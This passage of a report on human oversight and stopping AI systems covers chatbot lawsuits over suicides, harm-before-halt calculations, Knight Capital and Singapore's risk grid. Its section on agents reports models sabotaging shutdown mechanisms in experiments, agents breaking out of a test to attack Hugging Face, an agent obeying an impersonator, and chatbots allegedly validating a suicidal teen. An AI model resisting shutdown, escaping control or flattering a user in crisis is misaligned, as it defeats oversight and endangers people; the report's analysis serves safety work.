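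Moffatt noticed the error and sent Air Canada a screenshot. In February 2023, three months after Moffatt's question, an employee conceded that the chatbot's words were misleading and promised to report the problem so that the company could update the chatbot. Other customers may have received the same answer before or after Moffatt did. The tribunal did not order Air Canada to switch off the chatbot, but reporters could no longer find it on the website in the week of the ruling.

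### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents found his conversations with ChatGPT afterwards and sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025. Their *First Amended Complaint* includes claims of negligence and strict product liability for defective design and failure to warn. No court has decided whether the allegations are true.

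The parents allege that Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it about suicide over several months. According to Courthouse News, they claim that ChatGPT worked as designed, "to continually encourage and validate whatever Adam expressed". A later lawsuit by the state of Oregon, described in Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit* (2026), repeats the allegation that Adam wanted to leave a sign of what he was planning so that somebody would stop him, and that ChatGPT's reply discouraged him.

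OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company attributed the harm to his "misuse" and "unauthorised use" of the product, and noted that its terms forbid asking for advice about self-harm. OpenAI argues that the complaint quotes his conversations selectively. It also says that he had suicidal thoughts years before using ChatGPT, and that he told the chatbot that people around him had ignored him when he reached out to them. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called it "disturbing" to blame Adam for using the chatbot as its makers had programmed it to work.

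In early 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated the case with others against OpenAI. The total was 12 cases according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) and 13 according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). In August, another judge approved the group of lawyers leading the plaintiffs' side. The lawsuits were still undecided on 1 December 2026, when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* (2026).

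Nobody stopped the conversations with Adam while he was alive. ChatGPT still runs, although OpenAI has replaced the models behind it. In spring 2025, the company rolled back an overly agreeable update to GPT-4o, the model at issue in the coordinated cases, and on 13 February 2026 it removed the model from its consumer app.

### Detecting danger and acting on it

According to the complaint, OpenAI's automatic monitoring also flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with over 50% confidence and 23 with over 90%. Orlins reports these alleged figures in *Objection*, a newsletter strongly critical of the company. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times.

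Both sets of figures could be accurate. If they are, the system often detected danger but could respond only with more text. Even if OpenAI had reviewed only the flags of 90% or higher, a person would have had 23 chances to look at the conversation.

The parents also allege that OpenAI could have blocked these conversations automatically. They say the company already uses such technology when users ask for copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). An automatic block would not need a reviewer and might have prevented the worst replies. But it could also leave someone alone at a dangerous moment, so it probably needs to come with a way to reach a person.

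Lawsuits over a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, suggest that human review is not enough either. In June 2025, OpenAI closed an account that its safety system had flagged for conversations about gun violence, but it did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026, the user killed eight people, six of them at a secondary school, and then herself. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that two employees who reviewed the account considered the threat credible and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI says it concluded that the case did not meet its threshold for notifying the police.

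If the plaintiffs are right, the detection and the review both worked, and the company failed when it decided what to do. Closing the account did not end her access, since OpenAI's own filing gives figures for her use after June. OpenAI points out that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school and that her use fell sharply from November. It also argues that it does not have a licensed psychotherapist's duty to warn.

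A third lawsuit concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide on 22 April 2026. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), his parents allege that he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life 23 days before his death, and that nobody alerted them or the authorities. His mother was asleep in the same house. Someone who wants to help a person in danger has to find out who that person is and whom to call, whereas the shop's engineers can fix a recommender without knowing any of its customers.

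### Handing the conversation to a person

A company's customer-service chatbot can transfer a conversation to an employee, who may see what the customer has already written. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT usually have no counsellor to whom they can transfer a user in crisis. They mainly show contact details for an outside service, such as the 988 crisis line in the United States, which the user then has to call. Anthropic's app shows a banner listing such services when a classifier detects a possible risk. Laws on companion chatbots have begun to require crisis procedures.

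In September 2025, OpenAI began letting parents link their account to a teenager's. If the system detects signs of possible self-harm, trained staff review the case and decide whether to alert the parents. These alerts can only reach families that have already linked their accounts. For adults, the company said in August 2025 that it was exploring a way for users to name an emergency contact.

The evidence suggests that even the simplest handover, giving out a phone number, is unreliable. Common Sense Media, an American group that campaigns on children's use of media, assessed ChatGPT for Teens in October 2026. Oregon's lawsuit, as quoted by Freedom Bunker, reports that the chatbot offered no resource, not even a general medical one, in 25% of more than 200 prompts that called for a crisis response, which is at least 50 failures. The figure became public through Oregon, which is suing OpenAI,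 and test prompts may be harder or easier than real conversations.

In an earlier study, published in August 2025, Ryan McBain and colleagues at the research institute RAND asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. ChatGPT and Claude did not directly answer the questions that experts had rated very high-risk, but all three chatbots were inconsistent on intermediate-risk questions. A dangerous conversation may consist mostly of intermediate-risk questions, so doing well at the extremes is only partly reassuring.

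Wang and colleagues found 42 incidents in which someone tried to stop a system, override it or transfer to a person but did not regain control. In 25 of these, the user took part at every step, as in a conversation. Users of the companion chatbot Replika, for example, reported that it continued or intensified sexual advances after they rejected them. The databases contain only what people reported, so these counts don't measure how often handovers fail.

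Much of this evidence concerns what appears on the screen. It doesn't show how many people who see a crisis number call it, or whether an alert to a parent arrives in time. OpenAI claims that ChatGPT made more than 100 referrals in Adam Raine's case. If that is correct, ChatGPT passed Common Sense Media's test more than 100 times without a person ever taking over.

### The privacy cost of human access

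Letting people read conversations might help to close this gap, but it would also expose the conversations of many users who are in no danger. A rough calculation shows how many. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. For every 100 million users, this is 150,000 people a week. Suppose a company can choose between two classifier settings. The sensitive one flags 90% of these people and 1% of everyone else, and the strict one flags 60% and 0.1%. Suppose also that a reviewer spends five minutes on each flagged person. The flagging rates and the review time are invented.

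| Per 100 million weekly users | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk whom it flags | 135,000 | 90,000 |
| People at risk whom it misses | 15,000 | 60,000 |
| Other people whom it flags | 998,500 | 99,850 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 12% | 47% |
| Full-time reviewers needed | about 2,400 | about 400 |

With the sensitive setting, reviewers would read the private conversations of nearly a million people a week who showed no such signs. The strict setting reduces that number by nine-tenths but misses four times as many people at risk. A better classifier would reduce both kinds of error, but because people at risk are a small share of users, even a low false-alarm rate would flag many people who are not at risk.

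Some people confide in a chatbot because they believe no person will read what they write. If they expect a reviewer, they may confide less or move to a service with fewer safeguards. A mistaken alert can also do harm, such as sending police to someone's door or revealing a teenager's secrets to a parent who is part of the problem. In August 2025, OpenAI cited privacy as its reason for not referring self-harm cases to the police, although it was prepared to refer imminent threats to other people. This distinction is defensible, but it meant that nobody outside the conversation would be notified about someone in Adam Raine's position.

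Stored conversations can also reach people who have nothing to do with safety. Wang and colleagues describe how Meta's AI app published some users' medical questions and other personal conversations in a public feed without the users fully realising it. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the provincial government and the school district want the court to release most of a record of more than 29,000 messages, with only the sensitive parts blacked out. OpenAI wants all of it to stay sealed, arguing that disclosure could harm the police investigation. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley was due on 17 December 2026 to hear a newspaper publisher's request to open the records.

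The case for letting humans read conversations is strongest when the system flags a user repeatedly and with high confidence, as it allegedly did with Adam Raine. A company could limit review to such cases, show reviewers only the relevant part of the conversation and record who reads it. It could also alert a family or an emergency contact that someone may be in danger without sharing what that person wrote. Asking users to name a contact in advance seems the least intrusive option, because they choose who is alerted. But it doesn't help people who never name one, or who turned to the chatbot because they had nobody to name.

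## How harm grows until the system is stopped

When the shop's recommender shows a slimming product to the wrong customer, or its chatbot invents a returns policy, the first mistake affects one person, but the system can repeat it with others until somebody stops it. A short calculation gives a rough estimate of the harm that builds up before then.

### The calculation

The number of harmful outputs depends on three factors:

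harmful outputs = outputs per hour × share that are harmful × time to stop, in hours

The time to stop a system runs from its first harmful output to its last, so it includes the time people take to notice the problem, decide what to do and halt the system.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a large recommender produces 2 million outputs an hour and a fault makes 0.1% of them harmful, or 2,000 an hour. If engineers stop the recommender after 45 minutes, it will have produced 1,500 harmful outputs. If the same fault begins on a Friday evening and nobody acts until Monday evening, 72 hours later, it will have produced 144,000.

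To get from the number of harmful outputs to the amount of harm, we also need to know how bad they are and what happens afterwards:

total harm = harmful outputs × average severity + harm that continues after the halt

If each harmful output costs somebody $5 on average, the 45-minute fault does $7,500 of damage and the 72-hour fault does $720,000. Suppose one harmful output in ten also leads a customer to start a subscription, and after the halt she pays another $50 before she notices and cancels. The 72-hour fault then costs customers a further $720,000, all of it after engineers have fixed the recommender.

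Halving any of the three factors halves the number of harmful outputs, but the time to stop probably varies most between failures. Microsoft took Tay offline in less than a day, while Facebook's ranking fault lasted about five months, more than 100 times as long. A system that makes mistakes ten times as often as another, but is stopped in a hundredth of the time, does a tenth as much harm.

Reviewing every output takes far more people than halting the system. A person who spends a minute on each output can check 60 an hour, so checking all 2 million would take about 33,000 people on duty at once. One person with the means and the authority can halt the system, even if it doubles in size and the shop needs twice as many reviewers.

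That person needs to know that something is wrong, and reading a small sample of outputs can help. A reviewer who picks outputs at random and recognizes every harmful one they read will take about 17 hours on average to find the first. By then the system will have produced about 33,000 harmful outputs. Twenty such reviewers would take about 50 minutes, by which time the system would have produced about 1,700. Real reviewers miss some harmful outputs, so they would take longer on average.

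### What the formula leaves out

The formula uses a single error rate for the whole period, but a recommender that learns from its own results may get worse as it runs. Suppose the harmful share of its outputs starts at 0.1% and rises steadily by 0.1 percentage points a day. After 72 hours the share has reached 0.4%, with an average of 0.25%, and the system has produced 360,000 harmful outputs instead of the 144,000 expected at a constant 0.1%. Stopping it after 36 hours would have limited the total to 126,000, preventing almost two-thirds of the harmful outputs, because the harmful share is higher in the later hours.

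Average severity can also hide severe harm to a few people. A loss of $5 each for 144,000 people and a loss of $10,000 each for 72 people both come to $720,000, but the second is much worse if the $10,000 is someone's savings. Harms of equal size can also fall repeatedly on one person. A personalised recommender may show the slimming product 20 times to the same customer because her history keeps matching it, and the formula gives the same result as if 20 people had each seen it once.

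A shop can refund a purchase, and a tribunal could make Air Canada compensate Jake Moffatt, but nobody can reverse a death. Stopping the system quickly may protect other people, but it doesn't help someone who has already died. If a single output could kill someone, the company needs safeguards that work before the output appears, even if it has a good off switch.

The formula also doesn't account for whether errors happen separately or all at once. An advice line whose staff answer 10,000 questions a day and get 0.1% of them wrong, each for a different reason, would give about ten callers a day bad advice. A chatbot that answers the same questions perfectly, except on one day in 1,000 when a faulty update makes every answer wrong, would also average ten errors a day. But if the bad advice is about a medicine, ten people a day can each find a doctor, while 10,000 people who need one on the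 same day may not.

Shared errors can make otherwise harmless advice harmful. For example, if many investors follow the same stock-recommendation algorithm, they may buy or sell together and make the whole market more volatile. PDPC gave this example in the first edition of its framework in 2019, and ASEAN also uses it.

Suppose each investor sells $1,000 of a stock on a system's recommendation, and each sale lowers the price by 0.001% of its starting level. If 1,000 people sell, the price ends 1% lower, the average seller loses about $5, and the total loss is $5,000. If 10,000 people sell, the price ends 10% lower, the average seller loses about $50, and the total loss is $500,000. Ten times as many recommendations cause 100 times the total loss. People who buy the stock at the lower price gain some of what the sellers lose. Checking any one recommendation would not reveal the problem.

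### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Companies rarely publish enough detail to put real numbers into the formula. Knight Capital, an American broker that handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares, is an exception. On 1 August 2012, a fault in its order router cost it more than $460 million. The router, which was ordinary software rather than AI, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market without anyone approving each one.

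*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes what went wrong at Knight. The company settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter originally stopped Power Peg from sending small orders once they had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

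In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. Knight did not require a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the omission.

On 1 August, the seven updated servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and so kept sending orders after it had filled the customers' requests. The router produced more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second.

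In terms of the formula, the router made about 5.3 million trades an hour for 45 minutes. Nearly all were errors, because the 212 orders needed only a tiny fraction of those trades. At the same average rate, stopping the router after five minutes would have limited the total to about 440,000 trades. The actual rate may have risen over time, because one attempted repair spread the fault.

Knight could have found the problem before it did any damage. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". The market didn't open until 9:30. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

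When the market opened, senior staff saw that one account was rapidly accumulating shares. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block further orders. The monitoring screen didn't show the limit, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for halting the router, so technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

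The harm continued after the orders stopped. By then Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold short (sold without owning) about $3.15 billion of others, and its loss came from these positions. Other traders also gained or lost money, since Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume in 37 stocks whose prices moved by over 10%. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million for violating a rule on market access, in the agency's first enforcement of that rule.

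Knight had already had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to generate live price quotes, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved but did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

A shop might well take longer than Knight to notice a fault in its recommender. Knight lost its own money, and the losses appeared in its accounts within minutes. When a recommender promotes the slimming product, the harm falls on customers, and the shop's accounts show only a sale.

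### Singapore's test of severity and probability

Because faults can do so much damage, organisations need a way to decide which systems may run without review. Under Singapore's framework, they rate as high or low both the probability that a decision will harm the individual or organisation it concerns and the severity of that harm. The ratings form a four-box grid, with more human involvement where the risk is greater.

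The framework's main example is the food recommender at an imaginary online shop. IMDA's *Singapore Releases Asia's First Model AI Governance Framework* (2019) is the announcement that accompanied the first version, on 23 January 2019. IMDA set out the example in an annex:

- The shop wants to recommend food products automatically, based on what customers have browsed and bought, because this is efficient.
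- The possible harm is a recommendation that does not meet a customer's perceived needs.
- The severity may be low, because customers ultimately decide whether to buy.
- The probability may be high or low, depending on how well the system works.
- Because the severity is low, the shop can leave the human out of the loop.
- The shop can review this choice regularly. For example, if the system keeps promoting sugary drinks and concern about diabetes has grown, the shop may have to adjust the model.

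The second edition, from 2020, keeps the example and the advice to review the choice but omits the sugary drinks. This is a pity, because the drinks were the only part of the example that involved more than one recommendation at a time. PDPC describes the example as a simple illustration, though, and suggests that organisations try the method on harder cases.

The example relies on severity alone, since it allows the probability of harm to be high. ASEAN's guide is stricter. It treats a system as minimal-risk only if both severity and probability are low, and as high-risk if either is high. Read literally, this means a recommender that often suggests unwanted food could be high-risk under ASEAN's guide but acceptable without review under Singapore's. ASEAN probably doesn't intend this, because its guide also uses product recommendation as its example of a system with the human out of the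 loop.

PDPC notes that, besides the severity and probability of harm, organisations can consider whether the harm is physical, whether it is reversible, and whether involving a person is feasible. For example, it says a human in the loop would not be feasible in high-speed trading.

These factors can conflict, as they did with Knight's router. Its errors were extremely expensive, which is a reason for more human control, but nobody could have approved 1,500 trades a second. The grid doesn't resolve this conflict, because it defines human involvement mainly by who makes each decision. Knight needed someone ready to disconnect the router more than it needed someone to approve its trades.

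ASEAN comes closer to calculating total harm by asking organisations how many people the system affects or could affect, as well as how severe and how likely the harm is. The number matters because severity multiplied by probability gives only the expected harm from one decision, and the total also depends on how many decisions the system makes before somebody stops it. But ASEAN's grid has the same two axes as Singapore's, severity and probability, so a company could report how many people are affected and still ignore that number when choosing a box on the grid.

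### Adding up small harms

The calculation supports Singapore's conclusion that a shop needn't review every recommendation. At $20 an hour, 33,000 reviewers would cost about $48 million over 72 hours. They would prevent at most $720,000 of harm from the fault in the earlier example.

The shop may still have good reason to keep someone watching the system. Keeping one person on duty around the clock at the same wage costs about $175,000 a year. If that person can stop a fault in one hour instead of 72, this prevents $710,000 of harm. The job pays for itself if such a fault happens about once every four years, not counting sales lost during a halt. A test that measures only the severity of a single bad recommendation would miss this benefit, because each one does $5 of harm however long the system runs.

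The sugary drinks show how harm can add up without any fault. Suppose the recommender persuades a customer to buy one extra can a week, containing 35 grams of sugar. A single can makes little difference, but a year's worth contains 1.8 kilograms of sugar, or about 180 tonnes across 100,000 such customers. Each recommendation would still get a low severity rating.

The example's definition of harm is also too narrow. It counts a recommendation as harmful if it does not meet a customer's *perceived* needs. Someone who likes sugary drinks may be happy to see more of them, and a person with an eating disorder may feel that she needs a slimming product. Neither recommendation would count as harmful, even though IMDA itself gives the drinks as a reason to adjust the model. A shop that measured harm only by complaints and returns would miss these harms too.

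A better approach would be to score the pattern of recommendations as well as each one. The shop could estimate what happens to a customer who follows the system's suggestions for a year, and how many customers are likely to do so. ASEAN also recommends special consideration for vulnerable groups. This would help with the slimming product, because an average over all customers would make its effect look small.

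### When customers' choice protects them

PDPC's reason for the low severity rating is partly right. If only 2% of customers buy what the faulty recommender suggests, its 144,000 harmful suggestions lead to 2,880 purchases. When the harm comes from the purchase, customers' freedom to refuse has prevented 98% of it. This protection works best for products people can easily judge for themselves, such as a shirt in an ugly colour or a novel by an author they dislike. If they make a mistake, they can usually send the product back.

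Being able to refuse a suggestion protects customers less when they lack information. Someone with a nut allergy knows to refuse a cake only if the page lists its ingredients correctly. Customers also cannot easily object to a pattern when they see only one suggestion at a time. Someone who buys an extra sugary drink each week makes 52 free choices in a year, but is never asked whether she wants more sugar in her diet.

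Refusing to buy also does not prevent harm from the recommendation itself, such as distress at seeing a violent video or a slimming product.

A customer's choice may also endanger other people. When Amazon suggested combinations of goods that could help someone make a bomb, a buyer who wanted to make one would have accepted the suggestion willingly, but the potential victims had no say. Investors who lose money because thousands of others follow the same algorithm suffer a less dramatic harm, but they have no say either.

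Finally, the people whom a recommendation harms may be the ones least likely to refuse it. Suppose the shop shows a slimming product to 10,000 customers, of whom 100 have an eating disorder. If 20% of those 100 buy it and 1% of the others do, the vulnerable group makes 20 of the 119 purchases. That is 17% of the purchases from 1% of the audience. The overall purchase rate is only about 1.2%, so judging by the average, the choice to refuse seems to protect almost everyone.

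### When a chatbot replaces the list

Suppose the shop replaces its product list with a chatbot, and the customer asks, "Which snack should I buy?" The chatbot might recommend one product and explain why it suits her. She can still say no, so PDPC's argument seems at first to apply as before.

But a single answer gives her much less to compare than a list of a dozen products. She may also find it harder to tell advice from advertising. As *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) points out, ordinary online adverts are separate from the content around them, so people can scroll past sponsored results, block them or learn to recognise them. In a conversation, a company can build the promotion into the advice itself. Major companies are already experimenting with sponsored content in AI conversations, although some had called advertising in chat a "last resort".

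The chatbot can also supply the facts on which the customer bases her decision. If it wrongly describes a snack as nut-free, she can refuse the snack but has no reason to. Moffatt was likewise free not to buy the plane tickets, but this didn't protect him because he relied on the chatbot's mistake when he decided.

Severity also becomes harder to rate in advance, because the shop can inspect its catalogue but not a chatbot's future replies. A chatbot that starts by recommending snacks may go on to discuss allergies, medicines or an eating disorder, which a rating for "recommending food" would not cover. ASEAN's guide covers what it calls traditional AI and leaves generative AI, which includes today's chatbots, to later guidance. The guide does warn that language models have given convincing but wrong answers to medical questions.

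The chatbot will probably produce far fewer outputs than the recommender, but it may not do less harm in total. If it gives 20,000 replies an hour and 0.1% are harmful, it produces 20 harmful replies an hour and 1,440 in 72 hours, a hundredth of the recommender's 144,000. The chatbot does more damage if a harmful reply is on average more than 100 times as bad as a harmful product suggestion, which seems quite possible if some of the replies concern medicines or suicide.

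PDPC's argument fails if the shop offers an AI agent that can buy the food without asking the customer first, because she then has no purchase decision to make. IMDA's January 2026 framework for agents therefore considers more than Singapore's earlier test did. It still defines risk by likelihood and impact, but the factors it lists include how much the agent decides for itself, which systems it can reach and how easily someone can reverse its actions. An agent that schedules meetings is less risky in this respect than one that emails outsiders.

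IMDA also warns that errors can spread between agents. If one agent invents an inventory figure, others may order far too much or too little stock based on it. The simple formula would count that error once, even though it leads to many wrong actions. IMDA recommends ways to take malfunctioning agents offline and limit how much they can affect. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA Updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, IMDA updated the framework on 20 May with new practices and case studies, including some on systems with several agents.

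The number of people affected is not among the factors in the January list, although IMDA notes that the list is not exhaustive. An organisation can include it by turning the calculation round:

longest acceptable time to stop = acceptable number of harmful outputs ÷ harmful outputs per hour

If the shop can tolerate 10,000 poor product suggestions and the recommender makes 2,000 an hour, the shop has five hours to stop it. If the shop can tolerate only ten harmful replies and the chatbot sends 20 an hour, the shop has 30 minutes. The shop can't know the error rate of a future fault, so it should also repeat the calculation with a much higher rate. If a faulty update made every reply harmful, as nearly every trade was at Knight, the chatbot would reach its limit of ten in less than two seconds. No person could react in that time, so the shop would need an automatic limit or a way to test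 the update on a few customers first.

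## What a working stop consists of

A shop that has 30 minutes to stop a faulty chatbot needs more than an off switch. A person or program has to notice the fault, judge it serious enough to act on, and have permission to act. Customers who were using the chatbot need another way to get help. The shop also has to deal with any actions the chatbot has already started, and decide when to switch it back on. A stop can fail at any of these points even when the switch works.

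### From the first signal to the restart

Suppose an update makes the shop's recommender push slimming products at people who have been reading about eating disorders. The stop begins with a signal, which is anything observable that changes when the system goes wrong. The signal might be a run of complaints or a jump in the share of slimming products on home pages. People can misread a signal. When high-pressure alarms began at a DuPont chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, the operators blamed a long-standing problem with condensed water, according to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how people halt dangerous systems. The cause was a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers.

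The next part is a threshold, the signal level at which the shop should act. The shop might decide to act if any group of customers sees twice as many slimming products as it did the day before. It should set the threshold in advance, because during an incident there is usually a reasonable argument for waiting another hour. Even a clear threshold doesn't guarantee action. Pilots are required to break off a landing when the approach is unstable, but according to research that Perez cites, they do so only about 3% of the time.

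A person or an automatic rule must then have the authority to act, and the person who sees the problem may not have that authority. In Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, Harshil Parikh of the software company Checkmarx says of AI agents that "someone has to be able to stop it immediately, without a meeting". After a fire at a Chevron refinery in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the operator in charge of the unit order one. The shop could go a little further by letting customer-service staff hide a single product themselves and letting the engineer on duty switch off the whole recommender.

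That person needs a technical way to stop the system, such as a setting that hides a product or a saved copy of the previous version to restore. The stop shouldn't depend on the part that is failing. If the recommender's control panel runs on the same servers as the recommender, one overload can disable both.

The system also has to end up in a safe state. For the recommender, this is a page where people can still shop. Some systems have to keep running for a while to reach a safe state. The University of York gives the examples of a self-driving car, which may need a few tens of seconds to pull over, and a ship, which may need several days to reach port.

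After a system is stopped, someone has to check for effects that are still under way. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cyber test in which agents acted maliciously on GitHub, a platform where developers share code. AISI and GitHub then had to work together to remove what the agents had left there.

The last part is a set of conditions for restarting. American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, within days of its second fatal crash and before anyone had established the cause. They set no date for its return, and when they lifted the ban in November 2020, each aircraft still needed specified corrections before it could fly. The shop can likewise keep the recommender off until engineers have found the fault, fixed it and shown that the fix works for the customers the recommender harmed.

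### Perez's four questions

Perez, who teaches law at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, argues that the phrase "kill switch" makes stopping sound like a purely mechanical problem. He asks four questions about any stop:

- What can people interrupt, where, how quickly and with what side effects? (He calls this technical affordances.)
- Who may interrupt it, and over whose objection? (Interruption authority.)
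- What evidence is enough to justify doing so? (Epistemic triggers.)
- Whose knowledge counts when people start, confirm or dispute a stop? (Epistemic standing.)

The last question, how to treat a report from someone with no technical expertise, is easy to overlook because it has no obvious place in the sequence from signal to restart. A company that wants quick stops has to answer it in advance. It mattered with Tessa, the eating disorder charity's chatbot, because an official dismissed Sharon Maxwell's report until she produced screenshots.

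Perez then describes four types of stop, which answer the questions differently.

| Type | What people can interrupt | Who may do it | On what evidence | Whose knowledge counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple: an escalator | The whole machine, at once and usually safely | Anyone present | A danger that people can see | Everybody's |
| Sequenced: a process plant | The process, in stages | Trained operators, regulators and courts | Measurements that cross limits set in advance | Qualified experts' and officials' |
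| Networked: a railway | A train, in coordination with the others | Passengers raise the alarm, and drivers and controllers respond | Rules for each role | Passengers' and staff's |
| Distributed: AI agents | Parts of the system, while others may continue | Developer, deployer and infrastructure company, each for its own part | Mostly the company's own judgement | Divided among developer, deployer and user |

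A working stop needs someone who will use it as well as a switch. Early on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding people to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. Two incidents can't prove that the campaign made the difference, but nothing suggests that the button was broken in February.

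If a passenger pulls the alarm on a modern train between stations, the train keeps going, which passengers may not expect. The driver decides where to stop, since people can get out more safely at a platform. In 2013, passengers at Holland Park station in London pulled the alarm when smoke filled their carriage. They saw no response and couldn't open the doors, so about 13 of them climbed out onto the track. The alarm had worked, but nobody had told them. A customer who reports a dangerous chatbot reply and gets no acknowledgement is in a similar but less urgent position.

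On older railways, a guard protecting a stalled train put small explosive charges on the rail behind it. The next driver to run over one had to stop, and if no further signal came, he had to treat its absence as a danger signal. The shop could apply the same rule to its monitoring by treating an hour without data from the recommender as a fault.

Real systems mix these types. A shop can switch off its recommender about as easily as an escalator, but bystanders can't see when it malfunctions, so the recommender needs instruments and limits like those of a chemical plant.

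### Agents that get in the way

Control of AI agents is spread among several organisations. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that companies can turn off individual servers, but a powerful system runs across many of them, and there is "no single plug to pull". In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own systems without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

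An agent may also resist being stopped. Perez reports experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. Most models were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, even though the system prompt should carry more weight than a user's message.

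Those trials put the models in an artificial dilemma, so the figures don't measure how often agents resist in ordinary use. In another test, with realistic and harmless scenarios, agents resisted shutdown about 16% of the time. Agents can also be too obedient. One shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator's privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. An agent therefore needs a way to check who is giving a stop command.

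Perez proposes dealing with resistance by putting the controls outside the model. A model only produces text, so if it writes a request to send an email, an ordinary program with access to the email account has to send it. People can stop that program by revoking its password or cutting its connection, whatever the model writes. This is convincing as long as the agent has no way around these controls, but the agents in the Hugging Face attack had found one.

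### How an abrupt halt can do harm

A running machine may be keeping a hazard under control. A chemical reactor contains heat, pressure and half-finished reactions, and cutting its power at the wrong moment can cause the explosion or leak that the operators wanted to prevent, so they have to shut it down in a fixed order.

The disaster at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, shows how a reasonable halt can go wrong. On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the town. He set too few hand brakes to hold the train without its air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters cut off its fuel and switched off its electrical breakers, following the railway's instructions. The air pressure leaked away, and shortly before 1 a.m. the train began to roll. It derailed in the town centre, and the fire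 and explosions killed 47 people.

Stopping a chatbot abruptly can cut off someone in a crisis from their only contact. The risk in stopping a recommender is usually that other functions depend on the same system. If the model that ranks products also filters out items unsuitable for children, turning it off could remove the filter too.

Other organisations may also depend on the system. After the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, a University of Surrey paper advised governments to record the loss of access to advanced AI on national risk registers and in procurement terms. A buyer that has done this is more likely to have a fallback, such as a simpler service or a human process, to take over after a halt.

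Treating a halt as all or nothing causes some of the harm. Herrmann describes milder interventions, such as rejecting one decision or changing a threshold for a limited time, after which the automated system resumes by itself. A timed change suits an unusual situation, such as a street closed for a festival, but not a fault, because the timer may run out before anyone has fixed it.

### Stopping a recommender

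The shop's narrowest option is to disable one item. An employee adds the slimming product to a list of things the recommender may never show, and the other recommendations continue. This takes moments, but the system may replace it with the next slimming product, because it still scores such products the same way.

If one model in the system causes the trouble, engineers can disable just that model. An online shop whose "bought together" feature pairs dangerous goods can turn off the pairings and keep the rest of the page. This works only if engineers built the page to load with a part missing.

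A rollback replaces the running version with an earlier one. This deals with faults introduced by an update, even if nobody yet understands them. But the shop's log still contains customers' clicks on the faulty recommendations. If the earlier version trains on that log, it can learn the same behaviour, so engineers should mark or remove the data recorded during the fault.

The widest option that keeps the page working is to show everyone the same list, such as the week's bestsellers. One employee can check the whole list in a few minutes, and should, because it will include the slimming product if the faulty recommender has sold enough of it.

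The shop can switch to the bestseller list first and look for the cause afterwards. In the earlier example, the fault did $10,000 of damage an hour. If the bestseller list costs the shop less than that in lost sales, leaving the recommender running during the search does more harm than switching would. Once engineers find the cause, they can turn the healthy parts back on. Knight Capital's technicians instead looked for the fault while the router kept trading.

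None of these steps recalls a recommendation that has left the website. If the shop emails suggestions every morning, tomorrow's batch may already be queued, and somebody has to cancel it separately.

### Stopping a chatbot

For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent to disabling one item is to close a topic. A classifier looks for questions about, say, medicines or diets, and the software answers them with a fixed message. The classifier may miss a customer's question about whether a "detox tea" will help her fit into a dress, and it may wrongly block a request to return a diet cookbook.

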